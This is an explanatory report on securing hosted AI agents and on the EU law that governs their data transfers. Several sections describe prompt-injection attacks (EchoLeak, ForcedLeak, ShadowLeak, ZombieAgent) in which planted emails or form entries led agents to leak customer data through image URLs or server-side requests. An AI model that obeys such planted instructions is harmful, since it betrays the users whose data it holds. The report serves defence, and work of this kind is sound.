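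Aim told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim published its findings on June 11. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, includes Microsoft's notice. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and NIST rated it 7.5, mainly because only Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond Copilot. The entry lists no known exploitation. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, but Microsoft didn't specify in the notice which of the gaps it closed.

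Aim knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack, and that seems right about how the data left. Customers could still have limited the loss by restricting access to SharePoint sites, since Copilot uses the employee's own access and many employees can open far more sites than they need.

The claim that EchoLeak was the first flaw of its kind has weaker support. Reddy and Gujral's case study, *EchoLeak*, also calls it the first real-world example in a production system. But in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, an independent security researcher recounts reporting a zero-click leak in ChatGPT in early 2023. Microsoft's Bing Chat had the same problem, and Microsoft responded in May 2023 by restricting where images could load from. EchoLeak got past the same type of restriction two years later.

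### ForcedLeak: a trusted domain that had lapsed

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work on customer records. Many of its customers publish a web form where anyone can ask for a sales call, and each entry becomes a "lead" in Salesforce. In a demonstration, the security firm Noma put instructions in one entry, and when an employee later asked Agentforce about that lead, the agent followed the instructions. It collected the email addresses of other leads, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, and placed them in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent them out when it tried to load the image.

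Salesforce also limited which domains could supply images, but one domain on its list had expired. Anyone can register a domain name once its owner stops paying for it. The list identified domains only by name, so an attacker who bought this one would also have gained its permission to supply images. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma's warning that such a domain "retains its trusted status while being under malicious control". SecurityWeek adds that the lapse made the attack likely to go unnoticed.

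Customers had a better chance of stopping this leak than of stopping EchoLeak. The request went directly from the employee's computer to the attacker's server, so a company proxy that refused unlisted domains would have blocked it. The proxy would not have helped if an administrator had copied Salesforce's list of allowed domains into it, or if the employee was working from home without it.

Noma reported the flaw on July 28, 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged it three days later. Salesforce regained control of the domain and on September 8 began enforcing a list called Trusted URLs, which stops Agentforce from sending output to unlisted addresses. Salesforce said the list will "ensure no malicious links are called or generated" (The Hacker News, 2025). Noma published its findings on September 25. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* gives the severity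 score as 9.1 at first and 9.4 later.

The repair left customers responsible for much of the upkeep. According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, administrators have to add every outside domain that their agents use, or the agents may stop working properly. Each company now has a list that can become outdated in the same way. If a supplier goes out of business or the marketing department lets a campaign site lapse, the entry may stay because removing it might break something.

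The company could catch most of these by recording who asked for each entry and why, deleting the entry when the contract ends, and comparing the entry's date with the date of the domain's current registration. If a domain has been on the list for three years but its current registration dates from last week, it has changed hands.

### ShadowLeak: a request from OpenAI's own servers

Deep Research is a mode of ChatGPT that spends up to half an hour gathering sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail and other services. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how the company's researchers sent an email to a mailbox and then, as the user, asked Deep Research to study the day's messages. The agent read the planted email, found an employee's name and home address in another message, and opened a web address that contained them, all without anything appearing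 on the user's screen.

Neither the company's web gateway nor its endpoint software could have caught this, because the request went directly from OpenAI's servers to the outside server. The mail provider could have logged OpenAI reading the mailbox, but the user had asked for that. Only OpenAI could have noticed the outgoing request.

OpenAI already restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could load images. Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages that Deep Research could open, so the agent could send data to any destination. Embrace The Red identifies this as a general risk with such protections, since developers may not know about a good check built elsewhere in their company and leave it out of their own product.

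The final version of Radware's email succeeded every time in repeated tests. OpenAI later published most of what is plainly the same email in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), without naming Radware, and reported a 50 percent success rate when the user made one particular request. Radware had several variants of the email, so both figures may be accurate. Even at 50 percent, an attacker whose first email failed could send another.

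Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025, and found it fixed in early August. OpenAI did not acknowledge it until September 3. Radware went public on September 18, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. Its report includes no severity score.

OpenAI did not tell Radware what it had changed, but *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) explains the protection it now uses. A separate crawler, which has no access to users' conversations, records public URLs. An agent may open a URL automatically only if the crawler has already found it. The crawler will not have found a newly built URL containing an employee's home address, so ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user. OpenAI judged a list of reputable sites insufficient, partly because many such sites redirect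 visitors elsewhere. EchoLeak exploited the same weakness. By March 2026 the check covered Deep Research.

In January, Radware (2026) announced another flaw, ZombieAgent, that again let attackers send data out from OpenAI's servers. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* reports that ZombieAgent got around OpenAI's existing protections and that OpenAI patched it in mid-December 2025, about three months after Radware reported it. Embrace The Red calls the check on public addresses a significant improvement but expects that small amounts of information can still get out.

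### Controls left to the customer

Permissions at the data source are the most dependable control, because the vendor's mistakes don't affect them. OpenAI states in *Lockdown Mode* that connecting an app to ChatGPT does not override the permissions in the connected system. If an employee's account can't open the personnel files, neither can an agent that uses the account. The drawback is that the agent will answer some questions badly without any sign that it was missing a document.

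Customers can also restrict the connectors. OpenAI lets administrators of Enterprise and Edu workspaces choose which roles may use each app and when ChatGPT must ask before using one. Business customers can only turn an app on or off for everyone. While ForcedLeak was being repaired, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* for August 2025 announced that Agentforce would need a person's confirmation before standard actions such as cancelling an order, resetting a password or changing a customer's contact details. Salesforce warned that its service agents would ask more often, which brings back the approval fatigue that Anthropic found. Confirmation would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because the agent only read records and wrote an answer, and the browser sent the data out.

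Settings for links and images deal with that route directly. Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a switch for Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, that removes images and clickable links from an agent's replies. Staff then lose charts and have to find cited documents themselves. Salesforce's newer Agentforce Coworker, still in beta, redacts all links until an administrator lists the source as trusted. *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses the main Google Docs address as its example, but that address covers every Google customer's documents, not only the company's own.

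Glean, which sells workplace search and agents, lets administrators choose how closely a link must match one that a trusted tool returned before the agent may show it. The strict setting requires an identical link, so data added to the end of the address makes the link untrusted. The loose setting accepts any link on the same domain. The strict setting would presumably also reject some useful links that the agent builds itself, such as a search page with the customer's name already filled in.

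Salesforce offers prompt injection detection in beta, but the setting may have a drawback that is easy to miss. PromptArmor reads the terms as allowing Salesforce to train AI on customer data while the setting is on. An insurer's lawyers would want to settle that question before anyone turned it on.

### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest option, lets ChatGPT read only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request out of OpenAI's network. It also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis, and limits images in its answers. OpenAI announced the mode in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* on February 13, 2026, for Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans, and extended it to personal and small-business accounts in June.

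This would have prevented ShadowLeak by removing the product that leaked. But it would also remove the reason many people connect ChatGPT to their email, and search results may be stale or missing. OpenAI recommends the mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it.

Lockdown Mode has some gaps that its name does not suggest:

- In workspaces that a company manages, it doesn't automatically switch off connected apps. Administrators have to decide which ones to leave on.
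- It doesn't affect Codex, which has a separate internet setting with its own allowlist.
- Users with personal or small-business accounts can turn it off for a single chat. In a managed workspace, a workspace owner has to take the person out of the Lockdown role.
- It doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model. A hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still produce a wrong answer.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI's help page ranks app actions by their risk of leaking data. OpenAI advises against any action in an app that a company doesn't trust, and against any write action in a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. Reading from a trusted app ranks as less risky because it changes nothing an attacker could see, though the data it reads can still leak elsewhere.

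The ranking is useful because agents can leak data by means other than links, including email, which a list of trusted web addresses doesn't cover. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (April 2026) described two more patched flaws that began with text in a form. In one, Agentforce returned customer records by email. In the other, a Microsoft Copilot flaw that scored 7.5, an entry in a SharePoint form could trigger connected actions that emailed customer data to an attacker.

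### If the company ran the agent itself

Of the three cases, ShadowLeak would have changed the most if the agent had run on the company's own servers. The agent's request would have gone through the company's egress proxy, which could have blocked it for going to an unknown domain, or at least logged it. But a research agent has to open pages that nobody listed in advance. To keep it useful, the company would need something like OpenAI's check on public addresses, which requires an index of the web that few companies have.

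EchoLeak and ForcedLeak would have changed less, because the data left through the employee's browser. The gain comes from controlling the page that displays the answers. If that page had shown only plain text, the browser would have had no image to request. If it had allowed images from Microsoft's domains, the Teams relay would still have worked, and the company's firewall would have let it through because staff need Teams. With ForcedLeak, the company would have had its own list of allowed image sources, without Salesforce's lapsed domain. It would also have had to protect a token for its Salesforce records, like the ones thieves stole from Drift.

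None of this would have stopped the injection. The company would also give up the vendor's security team. Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI each repaired their own systems for every customer at once, whereas a company with its own agent has to find the flaw before it can fix it. The healthcare company that Maiti studied ran its own agents, and its audit found keys in start-up files. In-house hosting may be worth the trouble for a large bank with a security staff, but a mid-sized insurer would probably do better with a hosted agent that has narrow connectors and no live web access.

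### The Munich claim with a hosted agent

If the Munich insurer buys a hosted agent and connects it to the claims mailbox, the emailed claim that the agent reads at step 1 passes from the mail provider to the agent's vendor. The check on the mailbox therefore has to run at the mail provider. The insurer can limit the token to the claims mailbox, which keeps the agent out of the personnel department's email but still gives it access to thousands of other customers' messages. In ShadowLeak, the planted email and the stolen details were also in the same mailbox.

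A safer design uses a small program that gives the agent only the messages belonging to the open claim. But an agent that sees one claim at a time can't notice that two customers have sent in the same hospital bill, so separate fraud software would have to look for that.

Radware suggests stripping invisible text and odd characters from email before an agent reads it. That would remove white text on a white background but, as Radware concedes, would do little about a plausible sentence in plain view. The insurer would also have to clean the attached bill, and it can't refuse email from strangers because the agent's job is to handle that email.

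Step 6 is harder because the agent sends the closing email through a connector, so the message can go from the vendor to the mail provider to the claimant without reaching the insurer's scanners. By OpenAI's ranking, sending it is a write action that an outsider can see, which OpenAI advises against in Lockdown Mode.

The insurer can stop the agent from sending messages and let it write only drafts. The insurer's claims system would then send each message, so its recipient rule and scanners would apply again. If an adjuster reviews the drafts, the review page should show plain text, because a hidden image could otherwise leak the data before the adjuster decides.

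A dishonest claimant whose own address is on file would still be a risk, so the insurer can also limit what the agent writes. For routine claims, the agent could choose a decision and a reason from a fixed list, and the claims system could fill in the amount and the rest of the letter from a template. The agent would then have no free text in which to include another customer's diagnosis. The letters would be stiffer, and adjusters would have to write the unusual ones themselves.

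## The Spanish regulator's guidance: when an agent's tool call is a transfer under EU law

A hosted agent with narrow connectors may still be unlawful. If the Munich insurer's vendor works from the United States, the claims mailbox becomes readable there, and EU law sets conditions on that access however tightly the insurer has limited the token. In February 2026 the AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, its guidance on how the GDPR applies to agents. The guidance covers organisations that use agents to handle personal data, but not private use at home or the training of models.

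### The agent as a means of processing

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The AEPD regards an agent as a means that the controller has chosen, not as a controller or processor itself, so the company that deploys it stays responsible for what happens to the data. The company can't pass that responsibility to the employee who supervises the agent.

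The AEPD's main example is an agent that arranges a business trip. The agent notices the trip in an employee's calendar, contacts hotels, and checks the exchange rate, transport routes, weather and news. It then buys the tickets and sends the employee the plan. The AEPD argues that the legal analysis would be the same if an office assistant or a hired travel agency did all of this. It recommends starting with the version in which people do the work, to get past the "technological fog" that the word "agent" creates.

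Most outside services are easy to classify under data protection law. A weather service that receives a city and a date, and can't link them to a person, has no role. A translation company that receives text about a customer is a processor. A car-hire firm that uses the employee's details for its own business is a separate controller. A vendor that supplies the whole agent is a processor.

The company then has to add whatever the agent introduces. An agent that runs on a vendor's model may send a copy of the calendar to another company before it looks up the weather, which a human assistant wouldn't do. The AEPD describes tool calls as "de facto partial outputs" that can carry personal data outside without the user or the company noticing. An agent might also accept a website's terms or cookies in the employee's name, and so create a legal relationship that nobody intended.

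### The rule of 2

The AEPD also sets a minimum for security, the "rule of 2", an idea from browser security that Meta and others have adapted for agents. An agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It processes material that the company doesn't control.
- It can reach sensitive information.
- It acts without human supervision.

The agency's example of a forbidden design is an agent that answers email automatically. It receives messages that may contain an attack, it can read the user's sensitive files, and it can send replies or rewrite its own memory.

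The Munich claims agent has all three properties. It can't avoid untrusted input, because its job is to read email from strangers, or sensitive data, because the hospital bills it handles are both untrusted and sensitive. Only the third property can be restricted, so the AEPD's version requires a person to supervise any action that has an effect inside or outside the company. Taken literally, this includes calling the translation service and even saving a note for later, which would bring back approval fatigue. The insurer could reduce the number of approvals by letting fixed software make the routine calls, as suggested earlier for translation.

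The AEPD lists what a human reviewer needs: the authority to change the outcome, training, independence, the relevant information, and enough time for each decision. An adjuster with 300 drafts to approve in an afternoon does not have enough time. The quality of the review also matters under Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by machine. Refusing someone's claim could easily be such a decision, and the article sets stricter conditions where health data is involved. If the reviewer approves everything, the refusal would probably still count as a decision made solely by machine.

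The rule of 2 mainly concerns cybersecurity, as the AEPD acknowledges. An insurer could follow it and still send hospital bills abroad unlawfully, even if an adjuster approved each one. In its brief guidance on transfers, the agency tells companies to meet the GDPR's conditions, inform the people concerned and record the destination country. It tells those that can't to redesign the agent or choose another. It doesn't explain when a tool call becomes a transfer.

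### The three-part test

The GDPR doesn't define a transfer either. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national regulators sit, filled the gap with a test in the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023). There is a transfer when all three of these conditions hold:

1. A controller or processor, the exporter, is subject to the GDPR for the processing in question.
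2. The exporter sends personal data to another controller or processor, the importer, or makes it available in some other way.
3. The importer is in a country outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), whether or not the GDPR applies to it.

The guidelines are the regulators' interpretation and do not bind the courts, which had decided few relevant cases when the EDPB adopted them.

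Under the second condition, whether a hotel booking involves a transfer depends on who sends the data. In an EDPB example, Maria, who lives in Italy, books a hotel in New York on the hotel's own website. There is no transfer, because Maria is handing over her own data and is neither a controller nor a processor. If she books through an online travel agency in Europe, the agency sends her details to the hotel, and that is a transfer.

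The same reasoning applies to the AEPD's example of a business trip. An employee who fills in a New York hotel's form for a private holiday does not make a transfer under EU law. When the employer's agent books the room for a work trip, the employer is sending an employee's data to a controller in the United States, so it needs a legal route for the transfer. The importer is whichever company receives the data, not the agent, which is only software.

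In another EDPB example, George, who works for a Polish company, opens its database from his laptop on a business trip outside Europe. This is not a transfer, because George is part of the same controller. Giving the data to another company there would be a transfer.

The EDPB's examples of making data available include creating an account, granting access rights to an existing one and accepting a request for remote access. Approving an agent's connection to a mailbox closely resembles granting access rights to an existing account. On that reading, a transfer to a vendor abroad begins when the administrator approves the connection, and it covers everything the token can open, not only the messages the agent later reads. A narrow token would then reduce the size of the transfer as well as the damage a thief could do with the token. The EDPB hasn't applied its test to tokens in these terms,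 but an insurer would be unwise to wait until the first tool call to complete the paperwork.

### The permitted routes

The GDPR doesn't require the insurer to store data in the EU, and it provides three main routes for sending data elsewhere.

The simplest legal basis for a transfer is an adequacy decision by the European Commission. Switzerland, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are among the countries with one. A company sending data there needs no special contract for the transfer, though it still needs an ordinary contract with any processor.

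Without an adequacy decision, the exporter has to provide a safeguard. Most companies use the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Corporate groups can instead have regulators approve binding rules for the whole group. Either way, the exporter must assess whether the law and practice of the importer's country would let the importer comply with those clauses or rules. If not, the exporter has to add further measures, such as encryption with keys that stay in Europe, or stop the transfer. Such encryption rarely helps with agents, because a model or translation service needs the unencrypted text to do its work.

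The third route is to use Article 49's exceptions, which cover specific situations such as a transfer necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. The GDPR's preamble limits the contract exception to occasional transfers.

The EU's adequacy decision for the United States covers only American companies that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework and promised to follow its rules. The Commission adopted the decision in July 2023, and Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. The court dismissed the case in September 2025, holding that the United States ensured adequate protection when the Commission made its decision. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had struck down both earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020.

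The General Court's ruling left the framework in force, but it is weak evidence about the framework's future. The court examined the position as it stood in 2023 and didn't settle whether later changes in American oversight matter. Before connecting the translation service on this basis, the insurer should check that the company belongs to the framework and check the status of the appeal. It could also sign standard clauses, but these are only a partial fallback because they require the insurer to assess much the same American law.

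### TikTok: a transfer without moving the file

The Irish Data Protection Commission's (2025) €530 million fine against TikTok in May 2025 is a warning to companies that rely on regional storage. TikTok stored European users' personal data mainly in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China had remote access to it. *The TikTok Decision*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, confirms that the case began with this remote access, which the regulator treated as a transfer to China.

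Although TikTok had used standard clauses and additional measures, the Irish Data Protection Commission found that it had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" that these protected the data to a level essentially equivalent to that in the EU. TikTok argued that the Chinese laws at issue did not apply to remote access. But its own assessment had identified Chinese laws, on matters such as counter-espionage and terrorism, that differed materially from European standards.

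The regulator fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for failing to explain them to users. TikTok's 2021 privacy policy did not name China or the other countries involved, and did not mention that staff there could open data stored elsewhere. The regulator accepted the policy that TikTok adopted in December 2022, which disclosed both.

TikTok had also told the regulator throughout the inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, but in April 2025 it disclosed that it had found some there in February. An insurer whose agent chooses among dozens of services would find it even harder to be sure where all its data is stored.

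TikTok appealed. Halpin's *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* reports that in June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the rules. The court sent the order suspending the transfers back to the regulator, which had not clearly shown how it considered some of TikTok's arguments. It dealt with the fine in a separate judgment. TikTok says that the Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data. The law required TikTok to establish that the protection was adequate before its staff opened the data, so the regulator's case did not depend on such a request.

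George worked for the company whose database he opened from abroad, but the staff in China worked for other companies in TikTok's group, which the EDPB treats as separate parties. The difference matters for agents because suppliers often provide support from several countries. An engineer at an Indian supplier who opens a record stored in Frankfurt is in the same position as TikTok's staff in China.

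### The Munich claim, step by step

The table applies the test to the insurer's six steps, on the assumption that the insurer is the controller for the claim and that the claimant is writing about their own treatment.

| Step | Transfer? | Importer | What must exist before the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the emailed claim | Only if a vendor outside Europe can read the mailbox | Agent vendor | Processor contract and a transfer route, before anyone approves the connection |
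| 2. Look up the customer in Frankfurt | Only if the agent's vendor or a support company can read the record from outside Europe | That vendor or support company | The same, for each company |
| 3. Send text to the AI model | Yes, if a company outside Europe receives it | Model vendor or its subprocessor | Processor contract, list of subprocessors, a route for each country |
| 4. Call the US translation service | Yes | Translation company | Processor contract, plus proof that the company has joined the Data Privacy Framework, or standard clauses with an assessment |
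| 5. Hand over the payment | Not within the insurer, or to the Dublin payment company | None, unless a group company outside Europe makes payments | Adequacy decision, standard clauses or approved group rules if it does |
| 6. Email the claimant | No | None | No transfer paperwork |

For every transfer in the table, the insurer must also update its internal record of processing and its privacy notice. The AEPD expects the record to identify the destination country. TikTok's smaller fine suggests that a notice referring vaguely to "international partners" would be risky.

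Step 3 often involves two vendor companies. The insurer may have a contract with a model vendor's Irish subsidiary, which passes the text to its American parent for inference. The EDPB treats the subsidiary as the exporter, but holds that the insurer remains responsible and may be liable. The insurer therefore has to know which other companies its vendor uses and what they do with the text. Some vendors promise to keep inference in Europe, which would remove this transfer if the promise also covered support and logs.

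Using a European subsidiary of a foreign company isn't in itself a transfer. If the data stays in Europe and the parent can't access it, a transfer occurs only if the subsidiary hands data to a foreign authority. The EDPB still expects the insurer to consider that possibility before choosing the supplier.

The insurer might avoid the transfer at step 4 by removing the personal data first. The AEPD gives text translation as an example of a service that may have no data protection role, if the text contains no personal data and the service can't link the request to a user. But deleting the name and policy number from a hospital bill may not be enough. A rare diagnosis, a date and the name of a small hospital can identify a patient. It would be safer to send only the lines that describe treatments and prices, or to run a translation model on the insurer's own machines.

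At step 6 the claimant is the person the data concerns, so the EDPB's second condition is not met, even if they now live in Brazil. In the dishonest-claimant version, the closing email contained a second customer's details. If the claimant lives in Munich, sending that email is a serious data breach but not a transfer, and perfect transfer paperwork would not have prevented it.

### When the agent picks the recipient

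The table works because someone could list the recipients in advance. Suppose instead that a customer falls ill in Bangkok and the bill looks odd. The agent finds the hospital's address on the web and writes to ask whether the bill is genuine. The hospital is a controller in Thailand, which was not on the Irish regulator's May 2025 list of countries with adequacy decisions. The insurer has not signed standard clauses with the hospital, and the agent decides on the transfer seconds before making it.

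The exception for contracts might cover one such letter, because the insurer has to check the bill to settle the customer's claim. But the exception is for occasional transfers, and an agent makes it easy to repeat an action thousands of times. The insurer would find the exception much harder to rely on if the agent wrote to every foreign hospital on every claim.

The AEPD proposes a catalogue of approved services that serves as an allowlist. It records each service's version, reliability and suitable tasks, and the company sets the maximum range of tools and data for each kind of work. The insurer could easily add transfer details, though the agency doesn't propose this. An entry for the translation company would give its legal name, the country, the legal route for the transfer, the types of data it may receive and a review date.

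This would let the policy decision point enforce transfer law too. If the entry had no valid route for health data, it could refuse the call and pass the case to an adjuster. The network administrator from the earlier example could still add the translation service's domain in a minute, but the agent couldn't send a diagnosis there until a lawyer had completed the entry. In the case of the Bangkok hospital, the adjuster would decide whether the exception applied and could telephone instead.

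An agent can send too much data even to an approved tool. The AEPD recommends fixed formats for the data that agents pass to tools. An exchange-rate service needs two currencies and a date, so its form should have no field where an agent could put a patient's name. Similarly, the agency says that a company checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list can ask the organiser about that one person without downloading the whole list. In the Bangkok case, the insurer could ask the hospital whether it issued a given invoice number for a given amount, without attaching the bill. This would still involve personal data, but the hospital would learn little that it didn't already know.

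Approved entries also go out of date. The translation company might hire a subprocessor in another country while its web address stayed the same. The AEPD warns that suppliers change their terms unilaterally, and that software updates can lead to uncontrolled international transfers. It advises companies to control when updates go live, but they can't do that for a service on someone else's servers. The insurer would have to rely on the supplier's duty under the GDPR to announce new subprocessors, and on someone reading the announcements. The AEPD suggests having an agent check suppliers' changing terms, which it could do more often than a legal department would.

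The agency also recommends keeping a record of each run, so that the company can trace where data came from, when it changed, which services received it and for what purpose. For the Munich claim, a useful entry would show that the agent sent the treatment lines of claim 4471 to the translation company in the United States, under standard clauses, at 10:42. A web address alone would not identify the company or the country. The record can list the types of data sent without the values, so that it doesn't become another copy of the bill.

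The insurer needs the approved list to prevent unlawful calls. It also needs records to find any that got through. The records help it answer a customer's question or a regulator's inquiry, but they can't make an earlier transfer lawful.

### What the agent remembers

An agent also keeps personal data after the task is over. The AEPD distinguishes working memory, which the agent uses to do its job, from the logs the company uses to manage the agent. Both fall under the GDPR when they contain information about people.

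Working memory can cover a single session or last for months. A company's options range from putting everything into one store and letting the agent decide what to use, to separating memory by type of work, case and user. With a single store, the claims agent might bring a customer's old diagnosis into a dispute about a lost suitcase and send both to the model. The AEPD describes a customer-service agent that keeps past complaints to give better answers, and warns that a later customer could use prompt injection to extract them.

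The insurer could give each claim its own memory and delete it when the file closes. The long-term memory would then hold only general lessons, such as how a Lisbon hospital sets out its bills. The insurer would lose some of the benefit, because the agent wouldn't remember that a customer had asked for large print. That sort of preference belongs in the customer database, where the insurer can find and correct it.

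Customers can ask for a copy of their data or, in some circumstances, for its deletion. The insurer then has to search the agent's memory and logs as well as the Frankfurt database, and ask its processors to do the same. The AEPD wants companies to design their systems to do this from the start. Staff have rights too, since logs of prompts like Weber's contain data about them. The AEPD warns that such records can turn into "hyper-surveillance" of employees.

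When several departments share a model, its log might combine claims, job applications and legal disputes into profiles that no single department holds. The AEPD recommends a "no log" policy for such a model. The model's own log would record only the origin and type of each request, and each department would keep the content under its own rules. If the model runs outside Europe, this policy leaves fewer copies abroad, but the transfer still takes place when the prompt arrives.

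### Security logs and a team abroad

Zero trust and transfer law conflict most directly over the agent's security logs, which may contain copies of hospital bills. Large companies usually send these logs to a central security team, which often has analysts in several time zones.

Suppose the Munich insurer belongs to an American group, with analysts in Chicago and Bangalore who work for other companies in the group. In one of the EDPB's examples, an Irish subsidiary sends staff records to its parent's central database outside Europe. The EDPB counts this as a transfer because companies in the same group can be separate controllers and processors. Sending the agent's logs to Chicago would also be a transfer. Keeping them in Frankfurt would not avoid a transfer if an analyst in Bangalore could open them, as TikTok found with its staff in China.

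The insurer could employ the analysts itself, which would put them in George's position. The EDPB says a company must still protect the data against risks from foreign laws, and may even conclude that its staff shouldn't take their laptops to certain countries.

A more practical compromise is to keep the content of prompts and documents in Europe and send the central team only event records. Each record would give the agent's identity, coded claim and customer numbers, the tool, the destination, the amount of data and whether the request was allowed. A mistake would expose much less, but the feed would still need a legal route because the codes would be personal data for the insurer, which can match them to names.

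The events would be enough to detect the attack in the Munich example, since they would show one claim number with two customers' records. But to find the hidden text that caused it, someone has to open the hospital bill, and if an analyst in Bangalore does so, the insurer is transferring health data. The insurer could require a colleague in Europe to open such files, and would then have to pay for a European on-call rota or accept slower investigations at night. It could instead rely on standard clauses or group rules for the analysts abroad, but it would need an assessment of Indian law that could withstand the kind of scrutiny that TikTok's transfer assessment failed.

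Retention causes a similar conflict. Data protection law favours deleting logs early, but some intrusions come to light late. OpenAI discovered its agent's June intrusion into the Medicare portal only in August. After a delay like that, an insurer that deleted all its logs after 30 days would have nothing left to examine. The AEPD recommends separate retention periods for different categories of data, so the insurer could delete prompt text after a few weeks and keep the coded events for a year. An investigator could then establish which records the agent had opened and where it had sent data, but not what the injected message had told it to do.

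## Microsoft 365 Copilot: keeping model processing inside the EU

If a vendor ran its models in Europe and kept the data away from staff outside Europe, the Munich insurer could avoid much of the paperwork for data transfers. Microsoft promises something close to this to business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot. But it changed the arrangements several times in 2026, and an insurer that set up Copilot in January and never rechecked the settings could have been sending text from claims files to the United States by May.

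### What the EU Data Boundary covers

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process business customers' data in the EU and the four EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland). Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary* (2025) lists Azure, Dynamics 365, Power Platform and Microsoft 365 among the covered services. Customer data means any text, sound, video or image files that a company puts into these services, so the insurer's emails and hospital bills would count. The boundary also covers personal data in system-generated logs, where Microsoft replaces names with codes. Microsoft built the boundary in stages from January 2023 and declared it complete in February 2025 (Microsoft, 2025).

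Because the commitment covers processing as well as storage, it should also cover inference. But it doesn't match the legal rules on transfers. Switzerland is inside the boundary but outside the European Economic Area, so the insurer could still be making a transfer, though one that is easy to justify, even if Microsoft keeps its commitment. A Microsoft 365 customer that buys Multi-Geo, an option for storing data in several regions, falls outside the boundary even if its head office is in Munich.

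Microsoft also publishes a long list of exceptions. Staff outside Europe can sometimes open data stored inside the boundary, which Microsoft acknowledges is a transfer under European privacy law. They may do this only when a task requires it, and no copy stays abroad. For many services, customers can turn on Customer Lockbox, which generally makes Microsoft ask them before its staff open their data.

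Other exceptions come from security and support work. Microsoft's security teams work from several continents, so Microsoft gathers coded log data mainly in the United States and, in rare cases, transfers customer data. The insurer would have the same problem with its own analysts in Bangalore. The title of a support case may leave Europe, as may its description if a product engineer investigates, so an adjuster who reports a problem should leave out the patient's name. Previews and free trials fall outside the boundary. This affects agents because new features often start as previews.

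### Claude and flex routing, January to May 2026

Copilot uses OpenAI's models, which run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and Anthropic's Claude. At first, a company that wanted Claude in Copilot had to accept Anthropic's separate commercial terms. On January 7, 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, which means it handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's terms.

Claude remained outside the boundary after that change. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, explains that requests went from Azure to Anthropic's servers in Amazon or Google data centres, mainly in the United States, while Microsoft still stored the customer's data in Europe. Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers but left it off in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK. Only a Global Administrator, who has the broadest rights over a company's Microsoft account,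 could turn it on.

In April Microsoft introduced flex routing, which lets it run European customers' inference in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand peaks. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, a copy of Microsoft's notice to customers, gives April 17 as the starting date and says the setting is on by default. However, schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* reports that it might be off for large businesses, schools and public bodies, and advises them to check. Microsoft's documentation confirms the default only for eligible accounts created after March 25, 2026, and refers older customers to their notices.

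Changes to the setting could take up to a week to take effect. An administrator who turned flex routing off on April 16 might have had to wait until April 23 to be sure that no more prompts would leave the EU.

On May 4 Microsoft turned Claude on by default in Excel and PowerPoint for customers in the EU, the EFTA countries and the UK, with processing outside the EU Data Boundary. Word was to follow in the summer. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces the notice, which describes a setting for the Office apps that is separate from the general Claude setting. The new default applied wherever the general setting was off. As the notice is worded, that included companies that had considered Claude in January and decided against it.

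### The move planned for December

On November 5 Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive in charge of Copilot, announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Claude would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. The move includes Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work. Customers that already use Claude don't have to do anything. Lamanna wrote that Claude was still off by default in the EU and EFTA. That was true of the general setting but not necessarily of the setting for the Office apps.

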